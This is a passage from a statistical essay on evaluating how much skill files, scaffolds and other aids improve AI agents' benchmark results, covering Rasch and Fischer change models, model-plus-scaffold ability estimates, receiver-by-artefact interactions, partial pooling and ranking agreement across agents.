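| Receiver's ability | Baseline → assisted | Raw gain | g | Log-odds gain | δ |
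|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 25.1% → 36.9% | 11.8 points | 0.16 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0 | 50.0% → 55.1% | 5.1 points | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| +3 | 74.9% → 86.5% | 11.6 points | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1 |

The artefact adds one logit on every item for every receiver, yet the strongest receiver's log-odds gain is nearly four times that of the middling one. The middling receiver has the smallest gain because no item's difficulty is close to its ability. Some of the spread in log-odds gains across the SkillsBench agents could have the same cause. If so, that part of the spread would not reflect how well the agents used the files.

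### Fischer's model and its alternatives

The psychologist Gerhard Fischer built a general model around this cancellation. *IRT models with relaxed assumptions in eRm*, a manual for fitting it, dates its introduction to 1974. Its name, the linear logistic model with relaxed assumptions, refers to what it does without. The ordinary Rasch model gives each receiver a single ability. Fischer's model allows a separate starting level for every receiver on every item:

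P(pass) = σ(θi + δ)

where θi is this receiver's level on item i, with the item's difficulty already included. A language model can be excellent at chemistry and hopeless at accounting without upsetting the estimate, because θi cancels just as a did. The model also makes no assumption about how ability is distributed among receivers.

Rusch and Hatzinger (2011) explain in *Measuring Change* that software for ordinary Rasch models can fit a model of change by treating each item attempted with help as a separate, easier "virtual" item.

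The full model divides a change into a trend, which would have happened anyway, and the effect of the treatment. *Treatment Effects* describes how Fischer and Ponocny applied it to 87 patients with psychosomatic disorders, who rated 24 symptoms before and after treatment. All took medication, and 37 also had relaxation therapy. A change common to both groups could come from the medication or the passage of time, and only the extra change in the 37 can be attributed to relaxation therapy. A language model that starts each attempt afresh should show no trend, but a control with an irrelevant skill file would still measure the effect of a longer prompt alone.

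Fischer's model does not estimate the receiver's ability or the items' difficulty, and it requires the receiver to attempt the same items in both conditions. Rusch and Hatzinger contrast it with the linear logistic test model, which can use different items before and after if their difficulties are known, but brings back the assumption of a single ability.

For AI models, those difficulties would have to come from other AI models, not people. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) compared difficulties from people with those from nine language models, using a ten-question survey about hateful online comments. Scales built from the human and the model answers put the comments in much the same order (correlation 0.92), but the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. An evaluator who used the human difficulties would have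 misjudged what a given change in the models' answers meant.

Two later models deal with artefacts that help some receivers more than others. *Estimating latent correlations between repeated testings* (Andersen, 1985) gives each receiver a separate ability at each testing and estimates how strongly these abilities are correlated. If an artefact adds the same δ for everyone, abilities with and without it have a correlation of 1. But the correlation would also be 1 if the artefact halved every gap between receivers, which would help the weak more than the strong, so the evaluator also has to compare the spread of the abilities.

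The American psychologist Susan Embretson gave each person a separate quantity for change. In the model that Embretson, in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*, set out in 1991, performance on a later occasion depends on initial ability plus one or more "modifiabilities". With one artefact and one receiver, this amounts to

P(pass with help) = σ(θ + m − β)

where m is the receiver's modifiability. This is more realistic than a constant δ, but it gives up on the strong standard of comparability. An artefact's score becomes the average of m over whichever receivers took part, and a different group could have a different average.

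### Rasch gains beside normalized gains

Education researchers more often use a simpler procedure. They fit a Rasch model, estimate each student's ability before and after teaching, and take the difference. *Measuring Learning Gains in Chemical Education* (Pentecost and Barbera, 2013) compared this "Rasch learning gain" with g for 2,392 chemistry students at four American universities. The log-odds gains below are calculated from the average scores.

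| University | Average score | g | Log-odds gain | Rasch gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.3% → 35.1% | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| B | 41.2% → 49.3% | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| C | 40.4% → 44.6% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| D | 44.7% → 48.0% | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

All three measures put the universities in the same order, but the spacing differs. B's gain is 2.3 times A's by g and 1.8 times A's by the Rasch measure. The Rasch gains are also a third to two-thirds larger than the log-odds gains, as averaging would lead us to expect on a test whose items ranged in difficulty from −2.8 to 2.1.

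Pentecost and Barbera value the Rasch measure mainly because it connects a gain to particular content. The average student at university B began with an even chance of correctly answering a question about the conservation of mass when iron rusts, and ended with an even chance on a harder question about the definition of conservation of mass. A developer might likewise want to know which tasks a skill file enables a model to do, which can't be determined from a single number.

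Their procedure depends on fixing the questions' difficulties at their pretest values before estimating the students' final abilities. If the difficulties could also change, nobody could tell whether the students had improved or the questions had become easier for them.

Wallace and Bailey (2010), in *Do Concept Inventories Actually Measure Anything?*, found a case where the student with the lower g gained more in a Rasch analysis. They analysed 334 astronomy students' answers to 23 questions about stars. A student who goes from 1 right answer to 4 has a g of 0.14, and one who goes from 18 to 21 has a g of 0.60. (The paper prints the second figure as 1.57, but its own formula gives 0.60.) In the Rasch analysis, the first student gained 0.81 logits and the second gained 0.55. Wallace and Bailey suggest that g's bias towards students with high starting scores may explain the reversal.

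The example is less decisive than it looks, because a student's estimated ability in the Rasch model depends only on the number of right answers. On a fixed test, the analysis is therefore another way of stretching the percentage scale. Plain log-odds gains, 1.53 and 1.07, put the two students in the same order. Which order is right depends on whether the Rasch model describes how the students answered, and Wallace and Bailey's checks cast doubt on that. By the usual statistical test, 16 of the 23 items didn't fit the model, although many of the misfits were slight. A further test suggested that the items measured more than one ability.

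Subtracting abilities does not solve the problem of extreme scores either. Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of ability for a student who gets everything right. Wallace and Bailey avoided this by assuming a bell-shaped distribution of ability in the class, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The estimated gain near the ceiling then depends partly on that assumption, as it does in a Tobit model.

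In larger studies, switching to item response models has done little to change conclusions about whole groups. In *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), Wallace, Chambers and Prather applied such a model to 3,205 students' answers to 26 questions about light, and their results supported earlier findings from simpler statistics. They also warned that an average gain in ability hides how many students improved.

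Agreement between two gain scores is weak evidence that either one measures learning. In *Comparing the Weighted Gain Score and a Rasch-Based Approach for Estimating Learning* (June 2026), Aliyev, Backhaus and colleagues defended a measure that multiplies each student's raw gain by their pretest score. Among 170 medical students, it correlated at 0.93 with the Rasch gain. But the correlation was almost as high (0.92) among 1,000 simulated students who learned nothing, because their chance of answering each question correctly was 50% on both tests. Any two gain scores calculated from the same pair of tests tend to rise and fall together, whether or not the students learned anything.

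### Where the assumptions fail for AI models

Rusch and Hatzinger list the conditions that Fischer's model needs. The changes must be independent of each other, the effect must be the same for everyone in a group, and the items must discriminate equally well between strong and weak test-takers. Changes must also occur in both directions and not be too large. Human test-takers can violate any of these conditions, but AI models have some distinctive ways of doing so.

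A constant δ is implausible for an artefact that replaces the receiver's judgement. If every receiver copies a reasoning trace that is right 80% of the time, the estimated δ is 2.77 for a receiver that passes 20% alone, 0.98 for one that passes 60%, and −0.81 for one that passes 90%. Each estimate correctly describes the change in that receiver, but no single δ describes the trace, because a constant δ would keep the distances between receivers and copying brings them all to the same level.

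Another problem is that many receiver models either almost always pass a given task or almost always fail it. An artefact may then produce fail–pass items but no pass–fail items, which makes the estimate of δ infinite. Adding half an item to each count makes the estimate finite, but it then mostly reflects the length of the test, as it does with perfect scores.

The estimate can mislead even when neither count is small. Suppose a receiver's results never vary between runs, and a skill file reliably repairs 60 tasks and reliably breaks 15. The formula gives 1.39, as in the earlier example, but the file didn't raise the log-odds of success by 1.39 on any task. The two cases call for different advice, because the 15 breakages are bad luck in the earlier example and damage done by the file in this one. The four counts aren't enough to tell the cases apart, but you can do so by rerunning the receiver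 without the file. If its results hardly change, the breakages are damage, and δ merely summarizes how often the file helps and harms on this particular set of tasks.

The assumption of independence is in some ways safer for AI models than for students, because an AI model doesn't remember its first attempt. But Jo and Wilson argue that current AI systems systematically violate a related assumption, that errors are random noise. An AI model's answer can depend on how a question is phrased, its sampling settings and whatever else is in its context. Fischer's model deals with some of this, because if an item's wording makes an AI model more likely to answer wrongly, it does so in both conditions, and the effect becomes part of θi and cancels. The artefact's effect on the context doesn't cancel, because the artefact is present in only one condition.

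Dependence between items is harder to handle. If a skill file contains one faulty script that 15 tasks rely on, the 15 breakages are a single event, and a confidence interval that counts them separately is far too narrow. Resampling groups of related tasks gives a more accurate interval. For ordinary Rasch analyses, *Dependency and unidimensionality*, part of the documentation for the widely used program Winsteps, describes a check for dependence between a pretest and a posttest. The analyst finds the difference between the actual and predicted result on each item, then correlates the pretest differences with the posttest differences. A noticeable positive correlation means that the two sets of answers are not independent. Under Fischer's model that correlation can be harmless, because a receiver that is unusually good at an item will tend to do better than predicted on both tests.

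Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong receivers from weak ones. The usual extension of the Rasch model multiplies everything by a discrimination parameter, d:

P(pass) = σ[d(θ + δ − β)]

The ratio of fail–pass to pass–fail items then gives d × δ rather than δ. An artefact that raises ability by one unit would score 0.5 on items with a discrimination of 0.5 and 2.0 on items with a discrimination of 2. Rusch and Hatzinger point out that the data on change can't separate d from δ. This matters most when each artefact comes with its own tasks, because an artefact could score highly just because its tasks discriminate sharply.

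Tests for AI models do seem to differ a great deal in this respect. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% on the mathematics test MATH 500. On one of the paper's own tests, which asks for formal proofs, the same models scored 35% and 94%. The gap between the models is 0.36 logits on the first test and 3.37 on the second. A ceiling isn't enough to explain this, because log-odds already stretch the top of the scale. A mix of easy and hard problems may have shrunk the first gap, and the two tests may call for different skills, but a logit clearly doesn't mean the same thing on both. Arkoudas and Batzoglou sensibly used a model with a discrimination parameter in their own analysis.

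Guessing pulls the estimated δ towards zero, and it affects weak receivers most. Suppose an artefact raises a receiver's log-odds of knowing the answer by one logit on a test with four options per question. If the receiver starts with a 5% chance of knowing, lucky guesses add enough repairs and breakages to lower the estimated δ to 0.25. If the receiver starts at 88%, the estimate is 0.98. An evaluator comparing these estimates would wrongly conclude that the stronger receiver benefited about four times as much.

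This distortion can be large. For the economics students whose repairs and breakages Walstad and Wagner counted, δ is 0.58 before Smith and Wagner's correction for guessing and 3.9 after it. The corrected figure isn't trustworthy either, because it depends on a tiny and uncertain estimate of forgetting. Most agent benchmarks require files or working code, where blind guessing rarely succeeds.

### When the artefact helps some items more than others

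A constant δ also implies that the artefact helps equally with every item, but in practice effects vary widely. In Wallace and Bailey's astronomy class, the share of right answers to a question about how a star's lifetime depends on its mass rose from 29% to 74%, a log-odds gain of 1.94. On another question the share fell from 28% to 17%, a loss of 0.64. Pentecost and Barbera found that one chemistry question became easier by much more than the rest, which they attributed to the teaching. Gains were also far above average on the three SkillsBench tasks whose rules were found only in the skill file.

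Variation between items can look exactly like variation between receivers. Imagine a test in which half the items have difficulty −2 and half +2. A weak receiver has ability −2 and a strong one +2. One skill file adds two logits on the hard items and nothing on the easy ones, and another does the opposite. For each item, the effect is the same for both receivers. These are the values of δ that an evaluator would estimate from all the items together:

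| Where the file adds two logits | Weak receiver | Strong receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Hard items only | 0.32 | 1.78 |
| Easy items only | 1.78 | 0.06 |

Most of a receiver's changes occur on items near its own level, so those items dominate its estimate. The weak receiver's results vary a lot from run to run on the easy items, while it fails the hard ones nearly every time. With the first file, most of its repairs and breakages therefore cancel, and only a few reflect the help. The results in both rows reflect the items, but a reader would conclude from the first row that weak models can't use the file, much as *SkillForgeBench* concluded about skill files in general, and from the second that strong models don't need it.

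We can find out by estimating δ separately for the easy and the hard items. In this example, both receivers would then have a δ of two logits on the items where the file helps and zero on the items where it doesn't. If the receivers still differed on the same items, the effect would really vary between receivers, as in Embretson's model.

Fischer's model can also give every item its own effect. *Package 'eRm'*, the documentation for a program that fits the model, describes this as the starting point, after which the analyst can merge effects that look alike. Before any merging, SkillsBench's 87 tasks would need 87 artefact effects, plus 87 trends if there were a control group.

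Estimates of the effect on each item are also very imprecise. In a worked example by Rusch and Hatzinger, with 50 treated and 50 untreated people, the treatment's estimated effects on three items were 1.89, −0.79 and 1.91 logits, with standard errors between 0.57 and 0.83. Differences that large would be very unlikely if the treatment had the same effect on all three items, so a single average would describe its effects poorly. A benchmark that runs 18 agents three times each would estimate the effect on each item only slightly more precisely.

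A compromise is to treat the items' effects as varying around a common average, much as the 2024 study of antidepressants did for symptoms, so that estimates for items with little data also draw on data from the other items. For skill files, the model should also let those deviations depend on difficulty, since an artefact that mainly helps with hard items produces the illusion in the table. The evaluator can then check whether stronger receivers still appear to benefit more.

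Users of the Rasch model have another option. When items don't fit, they can revise the test instead of the model, as Meyer, Griston and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing*. That makes sense for a classroom test, whose author can choose questions that fit the model. For a skill file, it could mean dropping the tasks on which the file helps unusually much, which may be the tasks it was written for.

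It is better to keep the tasks and average their separate effects with fixed weights. In the example, the average would be one logit for both files and both receivers, because the easy and hard items would count equally regardless of which produced more changes. This works only if every receiver shows some changes on every kind of item. The strong receiver's results on the easy items would change in only about 4% of cases without help, so an evaluator would need several hundred such items, or repeated attempts at fewer, to measure the effect on easy items reliably.

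## Separating a language model from its scaffold, and solo ability from ability to use help

An AI agent combines a language model with a scaffold, but the item response models described so far give the combination a single ability. Most of them also assume that an artefact adds the same amount for every receiver. A recent study of coding agents gives the model and the scaffold separate abilities, and a recent study of people using chatbots gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with help. The second distinction matters more for scoring artefacts, because if receivers differ in how well they use help, no single number can describe how useful an artefact is to all of them.

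### A model's ability plus a scaffold's

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, set out to predict which coding tasks an agent would pass. They used public results from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (working at a command line) and GSO (making programs run faster). The same agent rarely appears on two leaderboards, but the same model or the same scaffold often does. They therefore gave each model and each scaffold its own ability and added the two:

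P(pass) = σ(θmodel + θscaffold − β)

A scaffold is a kind of artefact, so θscaffold corresponds to δ and, like δ, is the same for every receiver. But these agents have no unassisted attempts, because a model needs some scaffold to attempt the tasks.

Overlapping combinations of models and scaffolds let us separate their effects. Suppose model A has a total ability of 1.0 in scaffold X and 1.6 in scaffold Y. Y then adds 0.6 logits more than X. If model B has a total of 0.2 in X, the equation predicts 0.8 in Y, even if nobody has tested B in Y.

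The data can determine only differences like this 0.6. If you add 5 to every model's ability and subtract 5 from every scaffold's, the predictions don't change, so a scaffold's ability is meaningful only relative to another scaffold's. The predictions also don't change if you add 5 to every model's ability and every task's difficulty.

We can compare two scaffolds even if no model has run in both. If model A has run in scaffolds X and Y, and model B has run in Y and Z, we can compare X with Z through Y. Statisticians call a design connected when chains like this link all its parts. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, no chain links them to the rest, and the data determine only the sum of their abilities. Similarly, if a benchmark runs every model in one scaffold that appears nowhere else, we can't tell whether the scaffold is poor or the tasks are hard.

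The fitting program will still give separate estimates for the model and scaffold in an isolated pair, but its priors determine how the total is split between them. For example, suppose the pair's total is 3 logits, and the priors are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 for models' abilities and 1 for scaffolds'. The program will assign 2.4 logits to the model and 0.6 to the scaffold, regardless of their true contributions.

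A model that has run in only one scaffold is less of a problem if other models have used that scaffold too. Its ability is then the combined score minus the scaffold's contribution. But if the model and scaffold work unusually well together, all of that advantage is counted as the model's ability, and the error can't be detected from the data. The same applies, with the roles reversed, to a scaffold that has run with only one model.

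In the coding data, 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the combined analysis occur only once. Ge and colleagues warn that ability estimates for such scaffolds can't be accurate, and observe that those tried once with a capable model tend to rank high. Their ranking, which runs from AgentScope at 1.45 to a simple retrieval system at −2.95, is therefore a poor guide to choosing a scaffold. Claude Code's low position (65th) has better support, because Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench in several other scaffolds than in Claude Code.

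### Predicting combinations that nobody has run

To test the equation, Ge and colleagues hid all the results of some agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, then predicted them. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every success above every failure gives 1.

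| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The task's average pass rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary item response model that had seen the hidden results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The other two benchmarks run every model in the same scaffold, so they can't provide this test.

These are good predictions, but the baseline in the first row is easy to beat because it ignores the agent, giving GPT-3.5 the same chance of solving a task as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fairer baseline would use the model's ability and ignore the scaffold, but Ge and colleagues don't report one for hidden agents. It might do nearly as well, since the models' estimated abilities span 8.7 logits, while the scaffolds' span only 2.6 if we exclude the lowest, a retrieval system.

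*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) also found that scaffolds matter much less than models. It tested three models in each of two scaffolds across eight scientific domains. Of the variance that the analysis could explain, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% and the scaffold for 1.5%. Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of models and scaffolds. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released more than a year apart, while both scaffolds were standard ways of letting a model call tools. The scaffold's share would have been larger with more varied scaffolds or more similar models.

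### Good predictions are a weak test of addition

Ge and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the two abilities. The maximum rule sets an agent's ability to the higher of the two, and the minimum rule sets it to the lower. Another version multiplies the scaffold's ability by a sensitivity, λ, that differs between models. These rules give different predictions about which models benefit from a better scaffold. The last two columns show each rule's prediction for a model that moves from a scaffold with an ability of 1 to one with an ability of 3.

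| Rule | AUC | Gain for a model of ability 0 | Gain for a model of ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.939 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum with sensitivity λ | 0.939 | 2 × its own λ | 2 × its own λ |
| Maximum | 0.937 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.937 | 0 | 1 |

The better scaffold helps the weak model more under the maximum rule and the strong model more under the minimum rule, but the two rules predict equally well. The sum predicts better than either by only 0.002. Ge and colleagues chose the sum on this evidence, which is sensible for prediction because the sum is simple. But the test provides very little evidence about whether every model gains equally from a better scaffold.

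One reason is that they hid individual results this time, not whole agents. Each rule was fitted to most of each agent's results, so it only had to reproduce that agent's overall ability. With about three scaffolds per model on Terminal-Bench, and often fewer elsewhere, almost any rule is flexible enough to do that. The AUC also depends largely on telling easy tasks from hard ones, which all the rules do in the same way.

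Results on SWE-bench Pro show how small a difference of 0.002 is. Every model there ran in the same scaffold, so splitting an agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part adds nothing of substance. The split version still scored 0.005 below the ordinary item response model, presumably because of details of the fitting.

As a further check, Ge and colleagues estimated the models' abilities from a single scaffold, Terminus 2, and again from all the Terminal-Bench results. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.974. But both sets used the Terminus 2 results, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may be high because each model was tested with few scaffolds.

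In a different experiment in *Agent Psychometrics*, the sum of the model's and scaffold's abilities missed the agent's actual ability by an average of 0.79 logits across 30 hidden agents on SWE-bench Verified. With an error of that size, an agent predicted to have a 50% chance of solving a task would actually have a 31% or 69% chance. The error is also about as large as the log-odds gain that a typical SkillsBench agent got from its skill files. Some of the error must come from poor estimates for scaffolds with few results, so it doesn't prove that addition is wrong. But adding the abilities is too crude for measuring how much a scaffold or a skill file helps a particular model.

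Testing directly whether model and scaffold effects add requires closed loops, such as two models that have both run in the same two scaffolds. If they do add, three of the four totals predict the fourth. In a connected design, the number of independent checks is the number of combinations minus the total number of models and scaffolds, plus one. Three models that each run in the same three scaffolds therefore give four checks (9 − 6 + 1). A scaffold run with only one model adds no checks.

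The experiment by Cheng, Huang and colleagues on SkillsBench tasks had that three-by-three design, and its unassisted results contradict the additive model. Moving from OpenCode to Codex raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 18 points but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's by 11. If scaffolds added the same amount for every model, both pass rates would have moved in the same direction. Rescaling the scores cannot remove the reversal. Ge and colleagues warn that the additive model may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialized scaffolds, and the result fits that warning because GPT-5.5 and Codex both come from OpenAI.

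### People who are good at using help

Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025) studied 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without an AI model. Here the people are the receivers and the AI is the artefact. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, the questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and participants had access to either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People working alone got about 56% right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%.

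After adjusting for question difficulty and user ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 points and Llama raised it by 23. The models' solo scores differed by 32 points but their benefit to users differed by only six, so an AI's solo score is a poor measure of how much it helps. In *ChatBench*, a dataset of 7,336 conversations between people and two AI models about 396 questions, the models' accuracy without a user also failed to predict the accuracy of people using them.

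Riedl and Weidmann's item response model gives each person a solo ability, θ, and a collaborative ability, κ (kappa). In simplified form,

P(right alone) = σ(θ − β)

P(right with AI) = σ(κ − β)

If the AI added the same amount for everyone, κ would equal θ plus a constant, and one ability per person would be enough. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that using separate abilities, θ and κ, instead of one ability per person improved expected log predictive density (ELPD) by 50.9, with a standard error of 10.2. ELPD estimates how well a fitted model would predict new answers. An improvement five times its standard error is strong evidence that the two abilities differ, but it doesn't show that they differ by much, because ELPD is summed over all the answers and a small improvement on each can produce a large total.

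Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with low solo ability benefited most. On its own, that finding could be explained without a separate ability to use help, because an AI that added 1.5 logits for everyone would raise a person who scores 40% alone to 75%, but a person who scores 80% alone only to 95%.

Better evidence comes from a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else knows or thinks. People's scores on it predicted how well they did with the AI but not how well they did alone. One participant might type "help me answer this question" without including the question, while another might explain what they found difficult. The data are too imprecise to establish Riedl and Rosas's stronger claim that people with no theory of mind get no benefit from the AI. The estimated benefit for them is close to zero (−0.07), but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so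 a substantial benefit is still possible.

Copying can't explain all of the improvement, because people also did better with the AI on questions it couldn't answer alone. Those who benefited most on these questions tended to benefit most on the others (a correlation of 0.80). A person's advantage in using the AI was about the same on easy and hard questions. Letting that advantage vary with difficulty made the statistical model's expected predictions slightly worse (−1.7). The study had an 80% chance of detecting a pattern only 16% as large as the main effect.

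These results are about people. Nobody has shown in the same way that language models' ability to use skill files or reasoning traces is separate from their solo ability, though it would be surprising if all models used such help equally well.

### The receiver-by-artefact term

If the ability to use help varies, the equation for an assisted attempt needs two more terms:

P(pass with help) = σ(θr + δa + ur + γra − β)

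Here r is the receiver and a is the artefact. δa is the artefact's average effect, and ur is the receiver's general ability to use help, compared with the average receiver's. The last term, γra (gamma), is the receiver-by-artefact term, which is the extra benefit or harm when this receiver gets this artefact.

The u term doesn't affect which file is better for a receiver, but the γ term can. Suppose file A adds 1.0 logits for the average receiver and file B adds 0.4. A receiver with a u of 0.5 gains 1.5 from A and 0.9 from B. A is still better by 0.6, so evaluators with different receivers can agree about the difference between the files. Now suppose B suits this receiver particularly well, with a γ of 0.8. The receiver then gains 1.7 from B, which makes B the better file. How often real receivers differ in this way is a separate question.

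We can't estimate the size of γ from Riedl and Weidmann's study. Riedl and Rosas point out that a term for the match between a person and an AI can't be estimated with only one AI partner. A person who did well with GPT-4o might be good at using AI in general or might only work well with GPT-4o. Similarly, with only one receiver, we can't distinguish a good file from one that happens to suit that receiver.

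### How many receivers, artefacts and trials?

If R receivers each try A artefacts, we get (R − 1)(A − 1) checks on γ, so we need at least two receivers and two artefacts to get one check. To learn how much receivers typically differ, we must estimate the variances of u and γ. Even with perfect measurements, the standard error of each variance estimate is about √(2/n) of the true variance, where n is R − 1 for u and (R − 1)(A − 1) for γ.

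| Receivers × artefacts | Error in the variance of u | Error in the variance of γ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100% | 71% |
| 6 × 6 | 63% | 28% |
| 10 × 10 | 47% | 16% |
| 18 × 10 | 34% | 11% |

Ten of each seems a reasonable minimum for estimating γ, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much receivers differ in general. Testing more artefacts doesn't improve that estimate, because each receiver has only one u. Several versions of one model also give less information than the same number of unrelated models, since they probably use help in similar ways.

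Small groups of receivers also make the rest of the model harder to estimate reliably. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six language model benchmarks. The estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings and item difficulties when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by first estimating the effect in each pairing from repairs and breakages, which cancels out ability and difficulty, and then fitting δ, u and γ to those estimates.

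Each pairing also needs enough tasks. With 100 tasks, a 50% baseline and an effect of one logit, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.32, so a γ of 0.3 could easily go undetected. Repeating each attempt two or three times shows how much of the variation is luck and how much comes from particular tasks suiting particular receivers.

Testing ten artefacts with ten receivers, on 100 tasks with three attempts each, takes 30,000 assisted attempts, plus 3,000 unassisted ones that all the artefacts can share. That is about three and a half times the size of the SkillsBench experiment. Giving each artefact to only four receivers, in overlapping groups that keep the design connected, reduces the total to 15,000. This leaves 40 pairings. Estimating the receiver and artefact averages uses 19 degrees of freedom, leaving 21 to check γ.

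The artefacts must also be tested on the same tasks. In SkillsBench, each task has its own skill files, so a receiver may gain unusually much on one task because it is well suited to the files or because it is well suited to the task. Separating these explanations would require testing several alternative sets of skill files on the same tasks.

### Steadying the estimates with partial pooling

Even a large experiment leaves each pairing with a noisy estimate. An evaluator could take every estimate at face value, or ignore them and assume that each receiver gains δa + ur from each artefact. Partial pooling is a compromise that gives each measurement a weight according to its precision:

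pooled effect = w × measured effect + (1 − w) × (δa + ur)

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the measured effect and τ is the standard deviation of γ. To estimate τ², the evaluator takes the variance of the differences between the measured effects and δa + ur, then subtracts the variance expected from sampling error.

Suppose a receiver's expected gain from a file, based on the averages, is 1.0 logits, but its measured gain is 2.2 with a standard error of 0.6. If τ is 0.3, the weight on the measured gain is 0.2 and the pooled estimate is 1.24. Most of the difference between the measured and expected gains was probably luck. If the standard error were only 0.15, the weight would be 0.8 and the pooled estimate would be 1.96.

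The next table shows the typical error (root mean square, in logits) of each approach when τ is 0.3. For simplicity, it assumes that δa and ur are known exactly. The task counts are for a 50% baseline, an effect of one logit, and one attempt per condition.

| Tasks per pairing | Standard error | Measurement alone | Averages alone | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
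| About 110 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| About 450 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

With 30 tasks per pairing, partial pooling more than halves the error of the raw measurements but is only slightly better than using the averages.

Ge and colleagues used the same idea to test new agents with fewer tasks. They started from the sum of the model's and the scaffold's abilities, then updated it after each task the agent attempted. The starting estimate had an average error of 0.79 logits, which made it as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting estimate made little difference. The formula predicts roughly the same result. An average error of 0.79 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 logit, and 40 well-chosen tasks give a standard error of about 0.32, so the results of those tasks get about 90% of the weight.

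Partial pooling does worst on exceptional pairings, because it pulls them towards the average. If a developer has trained a model to work with a certain kind of skill file, the estimate from 30 tasks will understate the benefit. When an evaluator knows about such a connection in advance, it is better to add a term for it, such as one shared by all models run in their own developer's scaffold. Partial pooling then applies only to the differences that the term doesn't explain.

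The fitted model also gives a range to report alongside an artefact's average effect. Suppose δ is 1.0, the standard deviation of u is 0.4 and τ is 0.3. The benefit to a new receiver then has a standard deviation of √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5, so about 95% of receivers would gain between 0 and 2 logits. A receiver that passes half its tasks alone could see no improvement, or could rise to nearly 90% on tasks of middling difficulty.

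## Do different receivers rank artefacts alike?

Someone choosing between two skill files needs every receiver to rank them in the same order, but the scores can differ. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *SkillEval*, using the SkillsBench results, and found that most agents agreed fairly well. But in two experiments that compared several artefacts on the same tasks, receivers agreed hardly more often than chance.

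### How eighteen agents order the tasks

Han and colleagues calculated the raw gain of each of the 18 agents on each of the 87 tasks. For every two agents, they then checked each pair of tasks to see whether both agents had gained more on the same one. The share of task pairs on which two agents agree is their concordance, which is 1 if they rank the tasks identically and about 0.5 if their rankings are unrelated.

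The average concordance was 0.724. Of the 153 pairs of agents, 103 had a concordance above 0.7 and 146 had one above 0.5. The highest, 0.956, was between GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands, and the lowest, 0.385, was between GPT-5.4 Mini and Grok 4.3. Han and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of skills is largely consistent across agents.

They skipped a pair of tasks unless the two gains differed by at least 0.333 for both agents. This margin filters out very little noise. With three attempts per condition, gains are almost always multiples of a third, so unequal gains differ by at least that much. Apart from a few attempts with partial credit, the margin removes only ties, and a single lucky attempt out of twelve can still decide which task ranks higher.

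This kind of noise lowers concordance. Suppose one task's files raise the pass rate from 40% to 80%, and another task's files leave it at 40%. Two identical agents, with three attempts per condition, would rank the two sets of files in the same order only 71% of the time when neither had a tie. Real agents tend to repeat their results on a task, so the actual drop in concordance is probably smaller, but some of the disagreement in SkillsBench must be due to chance.

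Shared floors and ceilings have the opposite effect and raise agreement. If no agent can pass a task even with help, its gain is zero for all of them, and every agent will rank it below any task where the files work. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are like this, and the agents all gain something on the other 70 but rank those in random order. Their concordance would still be about 0.73, almost exactly the average in SkillsBench, even though they agree only about which tasks leave no room for help.

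A ceiling that only one agent has reached lowers agreement instead. On an easy task, one set of files might raise a weak agent from zero passes to two, while a strong agent already passes every attempt. On a hard task, another set might raise the strong agent from zero to two and leave the weak agent at zero. The two agents then rank the sets in opposite orders, although each set helped the only agent that could show a benefit.

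The biggest limitation of this analysis is that it ranks tasks together with their files. Han and colleagues found that the gains from one spreadsheet file, used unchanged on several tasks, differed by up to 66.7 points. Agents could therefore agree about which tasks a file can help with but disagree about which of two files is better.

### When artefacts compete on the same kind of work

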